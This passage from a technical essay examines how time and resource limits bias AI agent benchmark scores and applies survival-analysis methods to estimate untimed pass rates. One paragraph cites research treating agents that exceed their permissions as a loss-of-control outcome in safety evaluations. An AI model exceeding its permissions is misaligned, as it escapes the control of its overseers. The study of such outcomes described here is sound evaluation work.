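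Zhou and colleagues rescored these attempts at 17 shorter limits, counting a correct answer as a failure if it came after the limit. In 35 of the 36 combinations of nine pairings and four systems, at least one shorter limit kept 99% or more of the original accuracy. The exception, Qwen in OpenCode on GPQA-Diamond (a set of graduate-level science questions), lost more than 1% of its accuracy at every shorter limit, so even 155 minutes may have been too short.

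In eight of the nine pairings, all four systems kept at least 99% of their accuracy at two or more time limits, and their ranking was the same at each of those limits.

Arithmetic nearly guarantees that stability. A system with 80% accuracy that keeps 99% of it still scores at least 79.2%, so a rival more than 0.8 points behind cannot overtake it. The rescoring shows that these systems had time to spare, but not that their ranking would hold under a tight limit.

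The recorded times suggest that the ranking might change under a different time limit. A five-minute limit would probably hurt direct answers most, since the median direct answer took about seven minutes and the median attempt in a harness about four. A 20-minute limit would affect OpenClaw and OpenCode more, stopping over a tenth of their attempts but less than a tenth of the direct answers. The times alone don't show whether the ranking would change, because many of the slow attempts may have been wrong anyway.

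The results from Terminal-Bench and *AlphaDiana* are therefore compatible. In *AlphaDiana*, 90% of each of the four systems' attempts finished within about a sixth of the 155-minute limit. Terminal-Bench's standard limits stopped at least a quarter of one agent's runs before they could pass, but far fewer when the same model used a faster harness. A ranking can change when the agents differ in speed and the limit is short compared with the time that passing runs take.

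Buchanan and colleagues paid for new runs, which let them observe passes that came after the old limit. Rescoring existing runs costs almost nothing, but it can only test limits shorter than the original one. It also assumes that the agent would have worked the same way under a shorter limit, which a later section examines.

Replacing the time limit with a token limit would still penalise some systems, but different ones. With Qwen on AIME 26, a mathematics competition, OpenCode generated 24.6% fewer tokens than direct answering but took 49.6% longer. With Gemma on GPQA-Diamond, ZeroClaw generated more tokens than direct answering but took less time.

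### A method that went from last place to first

A limit on one part of a run can have the same effect as a limit on the whole. *NS-Copilot* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system for analysing brain recordings. The system writes scripts that feed the recordings through a pre-trained neural network and train a classifier on the output. Any script that runs for more than 300 seconds scores zero.

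In one test, the system had to classify recordings from 88 people as Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia or healthy. Liu and colleagues compared seven versions of the system, running each eight times. Six versions used different pre-trained networks and one used none. The scores are macro F1, an accuracy measure from 0 to 100 that gives each diagnosis equal weight.

| Version | Mean score, 300-second limit | Standard deviation |
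|---|---|---|
| REVE | 53.0 | 4.5 |
| No pre-trained network | 49.8 | 3.3 |
| EEGPT | 48.8 | 3.1 |
| CBraMod | 34.6 | 9.7 |
| EEGMamba | 30.1 | 4.4 |
| LaBraM | 28.4 | 3.9 |
| BrainOmni | 20.8 | 28.8 |

BrainOmni came last, but the standard deviation of its scores was larger than their mean. Five zeros and three scores of about 55 would produce almost exactly that mean and standard deviation, so the time limit probably stopped five of the eight runs.

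Liu and colleagues repeated BrainOmni's eight runs with more time. All eight now produced a score, taking between 318 and 680 seconds. The mean rose to 62.3, which put BrainOmni first by more than nine points, and the standard deviation fell to 3.3. BrainOmni had already ranked first on a similar test for Parkinson's disease under the 300-second limit.

They did not rerun the other six versions, so the new ranking compares one version with extra time against six without. But the limit probably had little effect on the other six versions' scores, because a single zero among eight runs would have spread those scores more widely than the table shows.

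In this case, slowness was a poor guide to quality. BrainOmni turns each recording into 4,096 numbers, more than any other network in the system, and Liu and colleagues attribute its timeouts to the computing this requires. Dropping the timeouts would have raised the score from the published 20.8 to about 55, much closer to 62.3. But if an agent runs out of time because it is struggling, dropping timeouts could make the score much too high.

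Liu and colleagues kept the score of 20.8 in their main results because it measures what the system produces under the time limit that applied to every version. The score is correct for that limit, but BrainOmni was the best of the seven options, and a reader who judged it by this score alone would reject it.

### Slow servers and small machines

BrainOmni's scripts needed more computing than the others. Equipment can also make a run slow. A run that spends 20 minutes generating text and 10 minutes executing commands just fits into a 30-minute limit. If the model server generates text at a third of the speed, the same run would need 70 minutes, so it times out.

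In published results, it is hard to separate a model's ability from the speed of its servers. In Terminus-2, timeouts dominated the results of four models that Buchanan and colleagues tested: GPT 5.4 mini, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 9B. The last three ran on servers of the hosting company Together AI, while most of the stronger models ran on their developers' own services, so some of the timeouts may be due to server speed.

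The speed of a single server may also change during the day. Anthropic has not measured this effect, but recommends doing runs at several times of day and on several days to average it out.

Some researchers lengthen the limits instead. *Mid-Harness* triples Terminal-Bench's limits because its own servers generate text slowly. The limit matters especially for the method it tests, which makes extra model calls. Before each step, the model proposes eight actions and makes all 28 pairwise comparisons between them, and the harness carries out only the winner. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, this method raised the pass rate of TMAX-9B, a small model trained for command-line tasks, from 21.7% to 27.3%.

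The comparisons take time even if many run in parallel. On TerminalBench-Lite, a related benchmark, they added the equivalent of about 26,600 tokens generated one after another to each run. At 50 tokens per second, that would take almost nine minutes, which is nearly all of the shortest official limit on Terminal-Bench. The method's advantage could therefore shrink under the official limits, or even become a disadvantage.

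Memory limits can affect scores in a similar way. Anthropic studied this after noticing that its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official leaderboard and that infrastructure errors were ending as many as 6% of its tasks. The benchmark specifies an amount of memory and processor capacity for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed exactly that amount and killed a sandbox as soon as it used more. The leaderboard's sandbox provider let sandboxes exceed it briefly.

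Anthropic then ran the benchmark in six configurations, from strict enforcement to no upper limit, using the same Claude model, harness and tasks each time.

| Upper limit on resources | Infrastructure errors | Change in pass rate from strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| As specified | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the specification | 2.1% | Within chance variation |
| None | 0.5% | +6 points |

Raising the sandboxes' resources to three times the specified amount reduced crashes, but the agents passed hardly any more tasks because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the pass rate rose by almost 4 points while the error rate fell by only 1.6, so at least 2 points of the increase must have come from something other than fewer crashes.

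Anthropic's explanation is that agents could now use approaches that need a lot of memory. In one task, fitting a statistical model called a Bayesian network, some models begin by installing many data-science packages. When memory is tight, the installation crashes the sandbox before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch, without packages. A tight memory limit therefore favours strategies that need little memory, just as a time limit favours fast ones.

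The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found that five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard differences of less than 3 points unless the configurations are documented and matched. It based that threshold on experiments with memory and processors, and the threshold would be far too low for time limits like those that separated Codex from Terminus-2.

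Faults in the sandbox can shift scores by a similar amount. Buchanan and colleagues describe an earlier repair of Terminal-Bench 2.0 by the company Z.ai, which installed a missing program and stopped some builds from running out of memory, among other fixes. According to Z.ai, these changes to the environment raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%.

### Timeout rates on the official leaderboard

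Entries on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard must use the official limits on time, processors, memory and storage. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent harnesses, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) calculated timeout rates from the entries' public logs. The table shows the examples they selected. Each entry covers 445 runs, five for each of the 89 tasks.

| Model | Harness | Score | Median run time | Timeout rate |
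|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | SageAgent | 78.4% | 5.7 min | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Mux | 74.6% | 5.5 min | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Terminus 2 | 64.7% | 8.9 min | 20.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Meta-Harness | 76.4% | 6.3 min | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Terminus-KIRA | 74.7% | 9.6 min | 18.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Mux | 66.5% | 5.9 min | 10.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Terminus 2 | 62.9% | 5.3 min | 18.2% |
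| Gemini 3.1 Pro | TongAgents | 80.2% | 11.1 min | 21.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Terminus-KIRA | 74.8% | 6.5 min | 9.7% |

These rates are percentages of all runs, while Buchanan and colleagues report percentages of failed runs, so these look much lower. If 11.8% of the timed-out runs passed here too, timeouts would make up 27% to 94% of failures, depending on the entry.

TongAgents has the highest figure and the best score in the table. About 94 of its 445 runs timed out but only 88 failed, so at least six timed-out runs must have passed on the work they had done before the cutoff. The official limit accounts for most of the gap between TongAgents' score and 100%, although these figures don't show how many of the stopped runs would have passed with more time.

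With GPT-5.3 Codex, Mux scores 9.9 points higher than Terminus 2, and differences in speed could explain the gap. Terminus 2 timed out on 20.7% of its runs, and it would match Mux's current score if about half of those runs had passed. Speed is a less likely explanation for the 11.8-point gap between Terminus-KIRA and Terminus 2 with Claude Opus 4.6, because both timed out on 18.2% of runs. Some harnesses evidently help a model in ways other than saving time.

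Median run time does not reliably predict the timeout rate. Claude Opus 4.6 had its shortest median time, 5.3 minutes, in Terminus 2, yet its timeout rate there was tied for its highest. Timeouts depend on the slowest runs and on each task's time limit, which the median does not capture.

The entries come from different teams and may differ in prompts, software versions and other settings, so they are not a controlled experiment. Across the 20 models with results from at least three harnesses, a model's best and worst scores typically differed by 13.6 points. Speed under the time limit is one of several possible causes of that difference.

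### One benchmark, several limits

Researchers who run the Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks outside the leaderboard set their own time limits. The table compares these with the shortest and longest official limits.

| Evaluation | Task with the shortest official limit | Task with the longest official limit |
|---|---|---|
| Official limits | 10 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| *Mid-Harness* | 30 minutes | 10 hours |
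| LongHorizon-Harness | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| Buchanan and colleagues, longest limits | 5 hours 20 minutes | 4 days 11 hours |

Tripling every limit, as *Mid-Harness* does, keeps the proportions between tasks, while a fixed five-hour limit gives the most extra time to tasks with short official limits. An agent that often times out on those tasks would gain more from the fixed limit, even though tripling allows twice as long for the longest task. The maintainers have since chosen a fixed limit for Terminal-Bench 4.0.

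Model developers' test conditions can differ from the leaderboard's in other ways. According to Buchanan and colleagues, Anthropic's scores for Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 come from 5 to 15 runs per task, which could use up to three times the specified resources. The leaderboard requires five runs and doesn't allow changes to the resources. In Anthropic's own experiment, tripling the resources had little effect on the score.

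The choice of harness may matter more. The same announcement generally used Terminus-2 but used Codex for OpenAI's models. Under the standard time limits on Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT 5.4 scored about 20 points higher with Codex than with Terminus-2. Each model may get a harness that suits it, but the comparison then also reflects the difference in speed between the harnesses.

On SWE-bench Verified, Guo and colleagues found that developers' published scores were typically 2 to 4 points higher than the best open-source results for Claude and Gemini models of the same generation. They attribute the gap to choices such as prompts, selection among several candidate solutions, and extra compute. They also warn that retry budgets and reasoning settings don't always match between sources. Without matched runs, a reader cannot tell how much of the gap comes from a better harness and how much from a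 larger allowance of retries or reasoning.

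## Can the untimed pass rate be recovered from limited runs?

Runs that all stop at the same limit do not determine the untimed pass rate, however many there are. In the proof described earlier, Glynn and Heidelberger compare two simulations that differ only after the limit and so produce identical records.

In the invented benchmark, without the time limit, agent A would fail every run that timed out and agent B would pass every one. A formula that gives the correct untimed pass rate for one agent is off by 20 points for the other, and a formula that gives the midpoint is off by 10 points for both.

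The proof does not rule out reporting a range instead of a single figure, making assumptions about the long runs, or letting some of those runs continue past the time limit.

### The range that remains

The untimed pass rate exceeds the timed one by P(X = 1, τ > c), the share of runs that would pass after the limit c. That share is at least zero and at most the timeout rate. Therefore

timed pass rate ≤ untimed pass rate ≤ timed pass rate + timeout rate

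For the invented benchmark, the range is 72% to 92%. Agents A and B are at its two ends, and an agent that passes some of its long runs could be anywhere in between, so the range can't be narrowed without further assumptions.

More runs make the two ends of the range more precise, but they don't reduce its width, which is the timeout rate. Imbens and Manski, in *Confidence intervals for partially identified parameters*, cover this case, the mean of a bounded quantity when some values are missing for unknown reasons. The true value can't be close to both ends of a wide range at once, so a one-sided margin at each end is enough. The 95% interval is about 70% to 93% with 1,000 runs of the benchmark, and would still be 72% to 92% with a million.

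These bounds prevent the false ranking described earlier, in which a faster but weaker agent scored higher at 30 minutes. The faster agent had no timeouts, so its untimed pass rate is 74%. The stronger agent's range of 72% to 92% includes 74%, so the evaluator can't rank them.

Some differences on real leaderboards are equally unsettled. In the Terminal-Bench 2.0 figures from Guo and colleagues, GPT-5.3 Codex scores 74.6% in the Mux harness and 64.7% in Terminus 2, with timeout rates of 8.1% and 20.7%. The benchmark grades unfinished work, so any passes by timed-out runs must be subtracted from the score before calculating the range of possible untimed pass rates. If 11.8% of those runs passed, as in the analysis by Buchanan and colleagues, the range is about 74% to 82% for Mux and 62% to 83% for Terminus 2. These ranges overlap, so even before allowing for chance, Mux's ten-point lead under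 the time limits doesn't establish that it would lead without them.

The range narrows if we assume that the runs cut off would have passed no more often than those that finished. The untimed rate then can't exceed the finished-only rate, which lowers the upper end from 92% to 90% in the example. This assumption seems reasonable for most agents, since failed runs tend to be longer than successful ones. But it didn't hold in the brain-recording experiment by Liu and colleagues, where BrainOmni's average was higher with extra time than among the runs that finished within the limit.

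### What survival analysis can add

Survival analysis is medical researchers' standard method for analysing records that end too early. Kaplan and Meier (1958) introduced its basic tool in *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations*. It estimates the share of items that last longer than a time t when observation of some items stops early, for example because a patient moves away or a laboratory needs the test equipment for something else. They call the event of interest a death and an early end of observation a loss. For agents, a death is a run that ends by itself and a loss is a timeout.

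In one of Kaplan and Meier's examples, a laboratory tests 100 items for two years and another 1,000 for one year. In the first year, 70 of the 100 and 750 of the 1,000 die, so 280 of the 1,100 items, or 25.5%, survive. Only the smaller group is tested for a second year, and 15 of its 30 remaining items survive that year. The estimated share surviving two years is therefore 25.5% × 50%, or about 12.7%. Leaving out the 250 items that survived their one-year test would give 15/850, or 1.8%, which Kaplan and Meier call absurd.

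The general formula multiplies such fractions together:

share lasting beyond t = product of (nⱼ − dⱼ)/nⱼ over all times tⱼ ≤ t at which some run ends

Here nⱼ is the number of runs still in progress just before time tⱼ, and dⱼ is the number that end on their own at tⱼ. A timed-out run counts toward nⱼ only until it reaches its time limit.

If every run has the same limit, no run is cut off earlier, and the Kaplan-Meier estimate is just the proportion of runs still in progress. For the invented benchmark, that is 100% until 5 minutes and 20% from 5 to 30 minutes. After 30 minutes the estimate is undefined, and Kaplan and Meier say only that it lies between zero and its last value, here 20%. In their own example, they could give an estimate for the second year because the laboratory had kept 100 items on test that long.

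*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can have one treat now or two later. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a small reward and end the episode, or wait for a larger one. In more than 80% of 84,540 episodes, the agent never took the small reward, so these episodes count as censored at step 20. The paper reports an average wait of 16.5 steps, counted only up to step 20, and makes no estimate for later steps.

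The same summary works for run times. If each timeout counts as 30 minutes, the average run in the invented benchmark takes 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10 minutes, compared with 16 without a limit. This average is useful for planning costs, but it doesn't show whether the runs that timed out would have passed.

The Kaplan-Meier formula is unreliable when limits differ between tasks, as in Terminal-Bench 2.1, which allows 10 minutes for some tasks and 200 for others. The formula estimates what would have happened to a run stopped at 10 minutes from runs on other tasks that were still going at that point. This is valid only if run times are unrelated to limits, but task writers give longer limits to tasks they expect to take longer. Kaplan and Meier suggest making a separate estimate for each group with the same limit, to check whether the groups differ. Within each group, however, no run continues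 past the limit, so nothing is known beyond that point.

### Passing and failing as competing events

So far the event has been the end of a run, whether it passed or failed. An evaluator would overstate the pass rate by making passing the event and treating failures as censored, along with timeouts. Censoring implies that a run could still have passed later, but a run that has submitted a wrong answer can no longer pass.

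The error occurs even without a time limit. In 100 runs of the invented benchmark, 72 pass and 8 fail at 5 minutes, and the remaining 20 end at 60 minutes with 8 passes and 12 failures. With failures censored, the Kaplan-Meier formula gives 28/100 × 12/20 = 16.8% as the share that never pass, and hence a pass rate of 83.2% instead of 80%. The extra 3.2 points come from counting 40% of the 8 failed easy runs as eventual passes, because 40% of the hard runs pass at 60 minutes. Censoring passes instead gives a failure rate of 63.2%, so the two rates add up to 146%.

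Statisticians call passing and failing competing events, since one rules out the other. In *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data*, Austin, Lee and Fine (2016) analysed patients hospitalised with heart failure. When they treated deaths from other causes as censored, they estimated that 43.0% of patients would die of cardiovascular disease within five years. The correct method gave 36.8%. The overstatement arises even if the two kinds of death are independent.

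The correct method estimates the cumulative incidence, which Austin and colleagues define as the probability that an event of a given kind happens by time t, before any competing event. At each time when runs end, it multiplies the share of runs still in progress by the fraction of those that pass at that time, then adds up the results. For the untimed benchmark, this gives 100% × 72/100 + 20% × 8/20 = 80%. The incidences of passing and failing add up to the share of runs that have ended.

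The cumulative incidence of passing by time t, P(X = 1, τ ≤ t), is the timed pass rate for a limit of t. Plotting it for every t is the same as rescoring the runs under shorter limits, as in *AlphaDiana*, and the curve ends at 30 minutes.

Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, applies this method to agents that can finish a task, stop safely or exceed their permissions. A run that uses up its budget of attempts counts as censored. The incidence of each outcome can then be identified up to the budget, provided that the evaluator fixed the budget in advance and didn't stop runs because of what the agent was doing. Bouke audited 102 agent-safety evaluations and found that 79 grouped running out of budget with failure. Readers of those results can't calculate the timeout rate, which they need to calculate the upper bound.

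### Extrapolating beyond the limit

To get a single figure from limited runs, the evaluator has to assume something about how runs end after the limit. The simplest assumption is that the chance of passing and the chance of failing each stay constant from step to step. Bouke shows that if a run still in progress passes at the next step with constant probability s and fails with constant probability f, it eventually passes with probability s/(s + f). Under this assumption, passes and failures occur in the same ratio before and after the limit, so the estimate equals the finished-only pass rate.

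Dropping timeouts therefore gives the right pass rate if runs that end later pass at the same rate as those that end earlier. In the invented benchmark, 90% of easy runs pass but only 40% of hard runs do. Dropping timeouts there gives 90% instead of the correct 80%, and the records up to 30 minutes contain no sign that the pass rate changes later.

Cancer researchers face a similar problem when they estimate what share of patients a treatment has cured. They follow patients until the relapse curve flattens out and count those who haven't relapsed as cured. If the study is too short, some of these patients will relapse later. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Maller and Zhou that the cured share is identifiable only if the study can last as long as the latest possible relapse. *Non-parametric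 cure rate estimation under insufficient follow-up using extremes* (2018) explains that with shorter studies, the usual estimate underestimates the share of patients who will ever relapse. For the same reason, treating timeouts as failures underestimates the share of runs that would ever pass.

A flat curve of pass rate against time is weak evidence that the study was long enough. In the invented benchmark, the share of runs that have passed stays at 72% from 5 minutes to 59 minutes, then rises to 80%. An evaluator who stopped at 30 minutes would have seen no new passes for 25 minutes.

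Silva-Resende and colleagues go further by fitting a Weibull curve, a flexible formula for the time to an event, and extending it past the end of the study. The extended curve can indicate how much longer to follow patients, but only if late events follow the same curve as early ones. An agent's quick runs on easy tasks are a poor basis for predicting its long runs on hard tasks, and evaluators could check the curve only by letting some runs continue longer.

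### Crashes and the limits of weighting

Runs also stop for reasons other than the time limit, such as a sandbox running out of memory or an outage at the model provider. Estimating what the pass rate would have been without these interruptions depends on whether they happened at random. Some may not be random. For instance, a struggling agent might start larger and larger programs and crash its sandbox just when the run is about to fail.

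Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that records of when and why each observation ended can't show whether the causes are independent. He imagined an animal exposed to several causes of death, with a potential survival time for each. The animal dies at the earliest of these times, and the researcher records only that time and its cause. For any such records, Tsiatis constructed a model with independent causes that reproduces them exactly. Infinitely many models with dependent causes fit equally well, so a good fit is no evidence that the causes are independent.

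The wrong choice can produce a large error. In Tsiatis's example, the chance of surviving one potential cause of death past time t₁ and the other past time t₂ is exp(−0.1t₁ − 0.2t₂ − 0.02t₁t₂). The last term makes the two causes dependent. If only the first cause existed, 37% of the animals would survive past time 10. A researcher with perfect records who assumed independence would calculate 14%, from exp(−0.1 × 10 − 0.02 × 10²/2).

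Extra information about each run can help. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which Tsiatis's result no longer applies when characteristics of the subjects are known, but only within two families of models that specify how those characteristics affect the times. For agents, the characteristics could include the task, the size of its files and the load on the server.

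Inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting uses information about each case without modelling every potential time. *Is inverse probability of censoring weighting a safer choice than per-protocol analysis*, a paper on clinical trials, describes two steps. The analyst first estimates each participant's chance of remaining uncensored, given what is known about them. The analyst then weights each uncensored participant by one divided by that chance, so that they also represent similar participants who dropped out.

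Weighting the finished runs works well when crashes are random, as in the earlier example of one crash per ten hours of running time. Without a time limit, the pass rate among finished runs is 80.7%, which is slightly too high because crashes remove more of the hard runs. Weighting easy runs by about 1.01 and hard runs by about 1.11 corrects it to 80%.

Inverse probability of censoring weighting requires every kind of run to have some chance of being observed to the end, a condition called positivity. Under a 30-minute limit, a hard run has no chance of finishing, so its weight would be one divided by zero. *Using inverse probability of censoring weighting to estimate hypothetical estimands* points out that a larger sample doesn't help when the chance is zero by design. The larger sample would still contain no similar finished runs to carry the extra weight.

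Weighting can also give the wrong pass rate even when the weights can be computed. In the earlier example of restarted runs, half the runs on hard tasks finish within 30 minutes, and these pass more often than the slow half. Giving each of these quick runs a weight of 2 restores hard tasks to their proper share, but the slow runs' results are still missing. The weighted pass rate is therefore 4 points too high, the same error as with restarts.

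Readers can at least tell from a timeout count that such a gap exists. If the record leaves out long runs altogether, they don't have even that warning. *Robust inverse probability weighted estimators for doubly truncated Cox regression* notes that observed data alone can't show whether positivity holds, and recommends testing how much the conclusions would change if it didn't.

### Letting a random sample of runs finish

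The evaluator can restore positivity by randomly selecting some runs before the batch starts and letting these preselected runs finish regardless of the time limit.

Glynn and Heidelberger proposed this in 1991 for a batch of simulations with one deadline. A preselected processor may continue past the deadline, but only if it has not yet finished anything. With a limit on each run, every run takes the place of a processor. For n runs, m of them preselected, the estimate is

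(1/n) · Σ X · 1(τ ≤ c), over all n runs, + (1/m) · Σ X · 1(τ > c), over the m preselected runs

where 1(…) equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. In words, the estimate is the timed pass rate of all the runs plus the share of preselected runs that passed *after* the limit.

The proof that it is unbiased is short:

1. Every run has the same expected contribution to the first part, E[X; τ ≤ c]. The average over n runs therefore has that expectation too.
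2. The preselected runs are a random sample of all the runs, so the second part has expectation E[X; τ > c].
3. Every run lasts either at most c or longer than c. The two expectations therefore add up to E[X], the untimed pass rate.

Nothing in the proof depends on how run time and success are related. It doesn't require independent runs either, because expectations add up regardless.

Suppose the invented benchmark is run 1,000 times with a 30-minute limit, and 100 of those runs are chosen in advance to continue to an hour if they reach the limit. On average, 720 of the 1,000 runs pass within 30 minutes. About 20 of the 100 chosen runs are on hard tasks and continue to the hour, and 8 of them pass. The estimated pass rate is 720/1,000 + 8/100 = 80%.

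The formula divides the late passes by 100 rather than 1,000 because a run that needs more than 30 minutes has only a one-in-ten chance of being preselected, so each late pass represents ten. Simply adding the late passes to the others would give 728/1,000, or 72.8%, which is hardly better than the timed rate. This is a form of inverse-probability weighting in which the evaluator sets the probabilities and so doesn't need to estimate them.

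### Why the draw comes before the run

Glynn and Heidelberger warn against using whichever unfinished runs finish first. Suppose half the hard runs last 40 minutes and pass 60% of the time, and the other half last 80 minutes and pass 20% of the time. About 200 of the 1,000 runs reach the limit. If the evaluator lets them all continue but stops once 20 have finished, all 20 will be 40-minute runs. From their 60% pass rate, the evaluator would estimate an untimed rate of 72% + 20% × 60% = 84%.

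Extending the runs that look promising would cause a similar error. If the evaluator randomly draws the runs to extend before any of them start, the choice can't depend on anything the agent does, and the evaluator can publish the list in advance. Drawing the runs beforehand matters even more when the stopping rule depends on the agent's output, as in the next section.

An evaluator can also choose which runs to extend after they time out, provided the choice is random. Kaplan and Meier show that following randomly chosen survivors past the end of a study removes the bias from their estimate. An evaluator could pick 20 of the roughly 200 timed-out runs at random and let them finish. The estimated untimed pass rate would be the timed pass rate plus the timeout rate times the pass rate of those 20. But the harness would have to keep every timed-out run ready to resume until the draw, and nobody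 could replace a chosen run that looked hopeless with a more promising one.

### What it costs

Letting all 1,000 runs finish would take 16,000 run-minutes. Stopping them all at 30 minutes would take 10,000. Letting the 100 preselected runs finish adds about 20 × 30 = 600 minutes, for a total of 10,600.

The saving reduces precision. Let A be 1 for a pass within the limit and R be 1 for a pass after it, with both otherwise 0. For independent runs, the variance formula of Glynn and Heidelberger becomes

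(Var A − 2 · E[A] · E[R])/n + (Var R)/m = (0.2016 − 0.1152)/1,000 + 0.0736/100 ≈ 0.00082

The standard error is the square root of the variance, or about 2.9 percentage points, compared with 1.3 if all 1,000 runs finish. Almost 90% of the variance comes from the 100 preselected runs. The 95% interval is roughly 74% to 86%, about half as wide as the interval from the bounds.

The evaluator could instead use the same 10,600 minutes to start only about 660 runs and let every one finish. The last column of the table gives the standard error for this alternative.

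| Preselected out of 1,000 | Run-minutes | Standard error | Standard error with fewer runs, all finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,600 | 2.9 points | 1.6 points |
| 200 | 11,200 | 2.1 points | 1.5 points |
| 500 | 13,000 | 1.5 points | 1.4 points |
| 1,000 | 16,000 | 1.3 points | 1.3 points |

If the evaluator wants only the untimed pass rate, fewer runs without a limit are better here, because hard runs that last an hour are too short for a limit to save much. Preselecting 10% of runs becomes more efficient only if hard runs last more than about seven and a half hours. If they last ten hours, the best share to preselect is about 27%, which gives a standard error of 1.9 points, compared with 2.2 for fewer runs without a limit at the same cost.

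Preselection also makes sense when the evaluator needs the timed pass rate anyway, for example to compare with a leaderboard. All 1,000 runs then contribute to the timed rate, and 600 extra minutes are enough for an unbiased estimate of the untimed rate.

Glynn and Heidelberger recommend preselecting a fixed fraction of processors and expect this to lose only a little precision, as long as the time allowed isn't too short and the fraction isn't too close to zero. In their setting, a processor can complete many simulations before the deadline, so few processors finish none. A time limit on each agent run often stops a fifth of the runs, so the loss of precision is correspondingly larger.

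On a real benchmark, the evaluator can improve precision by spreading the preselected runs over the tasks. With 100 tasks and ten runs of each, the evaluator could randomly choose one run per task to exempt from the limit. Each run still has a one-in-ten chance of being exempt, so the estimate remains unbiased, and hard tasks always make up the right share of the exempt runs. The standard error for those 100 tasks is then about 2.3 points.

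Preselected runs must receive the same instructions as the others. Bouke notes that an agent aware of its budget may behave differently as the budget runs out, so results under one budget don't apply to another. If the prompt mentions 30 minutes, the preselected runs show what an agent working to that deadline would achieve if nobody enforced it. An agent told to take as long as it needs might do better or worse.

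Some runs would never end, so even preselected runs need a final limit, perhaps eight hours. The estimate is then a lower bound on the untimed pass rate, and the upper bound is higher by the share of preselected runs still going after eight hours. If 1 of the 100 preselected runs is still going, the bounds are one percentage point apart before accounting for sampling error, compared with 20 points under the 30-minute limit alone.

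## What if the decision to stop depends on what the agent has produced?

The methods described so far assume that a clock ends the run or the batch, regardless of what the agent has produced. In practice, an agent that knows its deadline may submit a quick answer. An evaluator may also retry a task until the agent passes, or use a monitoring program to end runs that look stuck. Retrying and monitoring are both examples of output-dependent stopping, where a rule ends a run or a batch because of what it has produced so far.

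| What depends on the output | What still works | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Only the run time | Per-worker average under a fixed batch budget | Nothing new |
| The agent's way of working, because it knows the limit | Timed pass rate for the limit the agent knew | Rescoring long runs at a shorter limit |
| The number of attempts, because a pass ends them | The first attempt alone, or Haldane's correction | Plain averages over attempts |
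| Which runs a monitor stops | Preselected runs, if the agent can't tell | Dropping the stopped runs |

### Run times that depend on the output

*Late but Valuable* (2026) timed a model that reasoned before returning "accept" or "reject". Across 1,200 answers, the median acceptance took 4.61 seconds and the median rejection took 1.99. With a limit of 2.1 seconds per answer, 20% of the acceptances and 51% of the rejections arrived in time. Acceptances made up 19% of all answers but only 8% of those that met the limit.

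A batch deadline is less harmful. Suppose several workers each produce such answers for ten minutes, and no answer takes longer than that. The expected average of the workers' acceptance rates is then 19%, even though accepted answers are slow to produce. This follows from the batch identity that Glynn and Heidelberger use. Its proof reorders the finished runs but keeps each result paired with its own run time.

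Finishing the runs in progress and pooling all the results still works, because Wald's equation allows the stopping rule to use anything known about past runs. But the evaluator must not move the deadline in response to the results, for example by adding an hour because the score looks low.

### Agents that know their time limit

Some evaluators tell the agent about its limit. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on the mathematics platform MathArena, reproduces a prompt that includes the start time, the deadline, instructions for checking the clock, and a warning that exceeding the limit counts as incorrect. If the agent uses up its cost budget, it gets a second message and a few minutes to write a final answer from its saved work.

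An agent that knows its time limit may work differently with 30 minutes than with 60. This undermines rescoring long runs at a shorter limit, as in *AlphaDiana*. Let S(c, d) be the share of runs that pass within c minutes when the agent believes it has d minutes. Rescoring 60-minute runs at 30 minutes measures S(30, 60), while the score under a real 30-minute limit is S(30, 30). The two are equal if the agent doesn't know its limit or ignores it.

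In the invented benchmark, the agent needs an hour for a hard task, so rescoring at 30 minutes gives 72%. Suppose that an agent told it has 30 minutes switches to a method that takes 25 minutes on hard tasks and passes 25% of them. It then scores 72% + 20% × 25% = 77%, so the rescored figure is 5 points too low. If the deadline also makes the agent skip its checks on easy tasks, so that it passes 80% of them instead of 90%, it scores 64% + 5% = 69%, and the rescored figure is 3 points too high.

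If an agent used information about its time limit perfectly, that information would never lower its score, because the agent could always work as if it had an hour. Rescoring would then give a lower bound on the real score. Real agents might rush or misjudge the time, so their real scores could be lower than the rescored ones.

The bounds from the previous section also fail when the agent uses the quicker method. The agent then passes 77% with no timeouts, so the range for the untimed pass rate shrinks to the single value 77%. With no limit in its prompt, the same agent would pass 80%. The 3-point difference comes from runs that finished early with a worse answer, which look like ordinary failures. Preselected runs don't help identify them, because they have the same prompt and also finish in 25 minutes.

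### How much do agents adapt?

*AgentTime* provides the most direct measurements. It removed the time limits from 222 tasks and told agents to work for a full stated period. Each agent attempted each task three times, with the longest period usually 16 times the shortest. When asked to work 16 times as long on the same task, GPT-6 Astra ran 12.1 times as long, GPT-5.6 Sol 5.0 times and Claude Fable 5.1 only 1.9 times.

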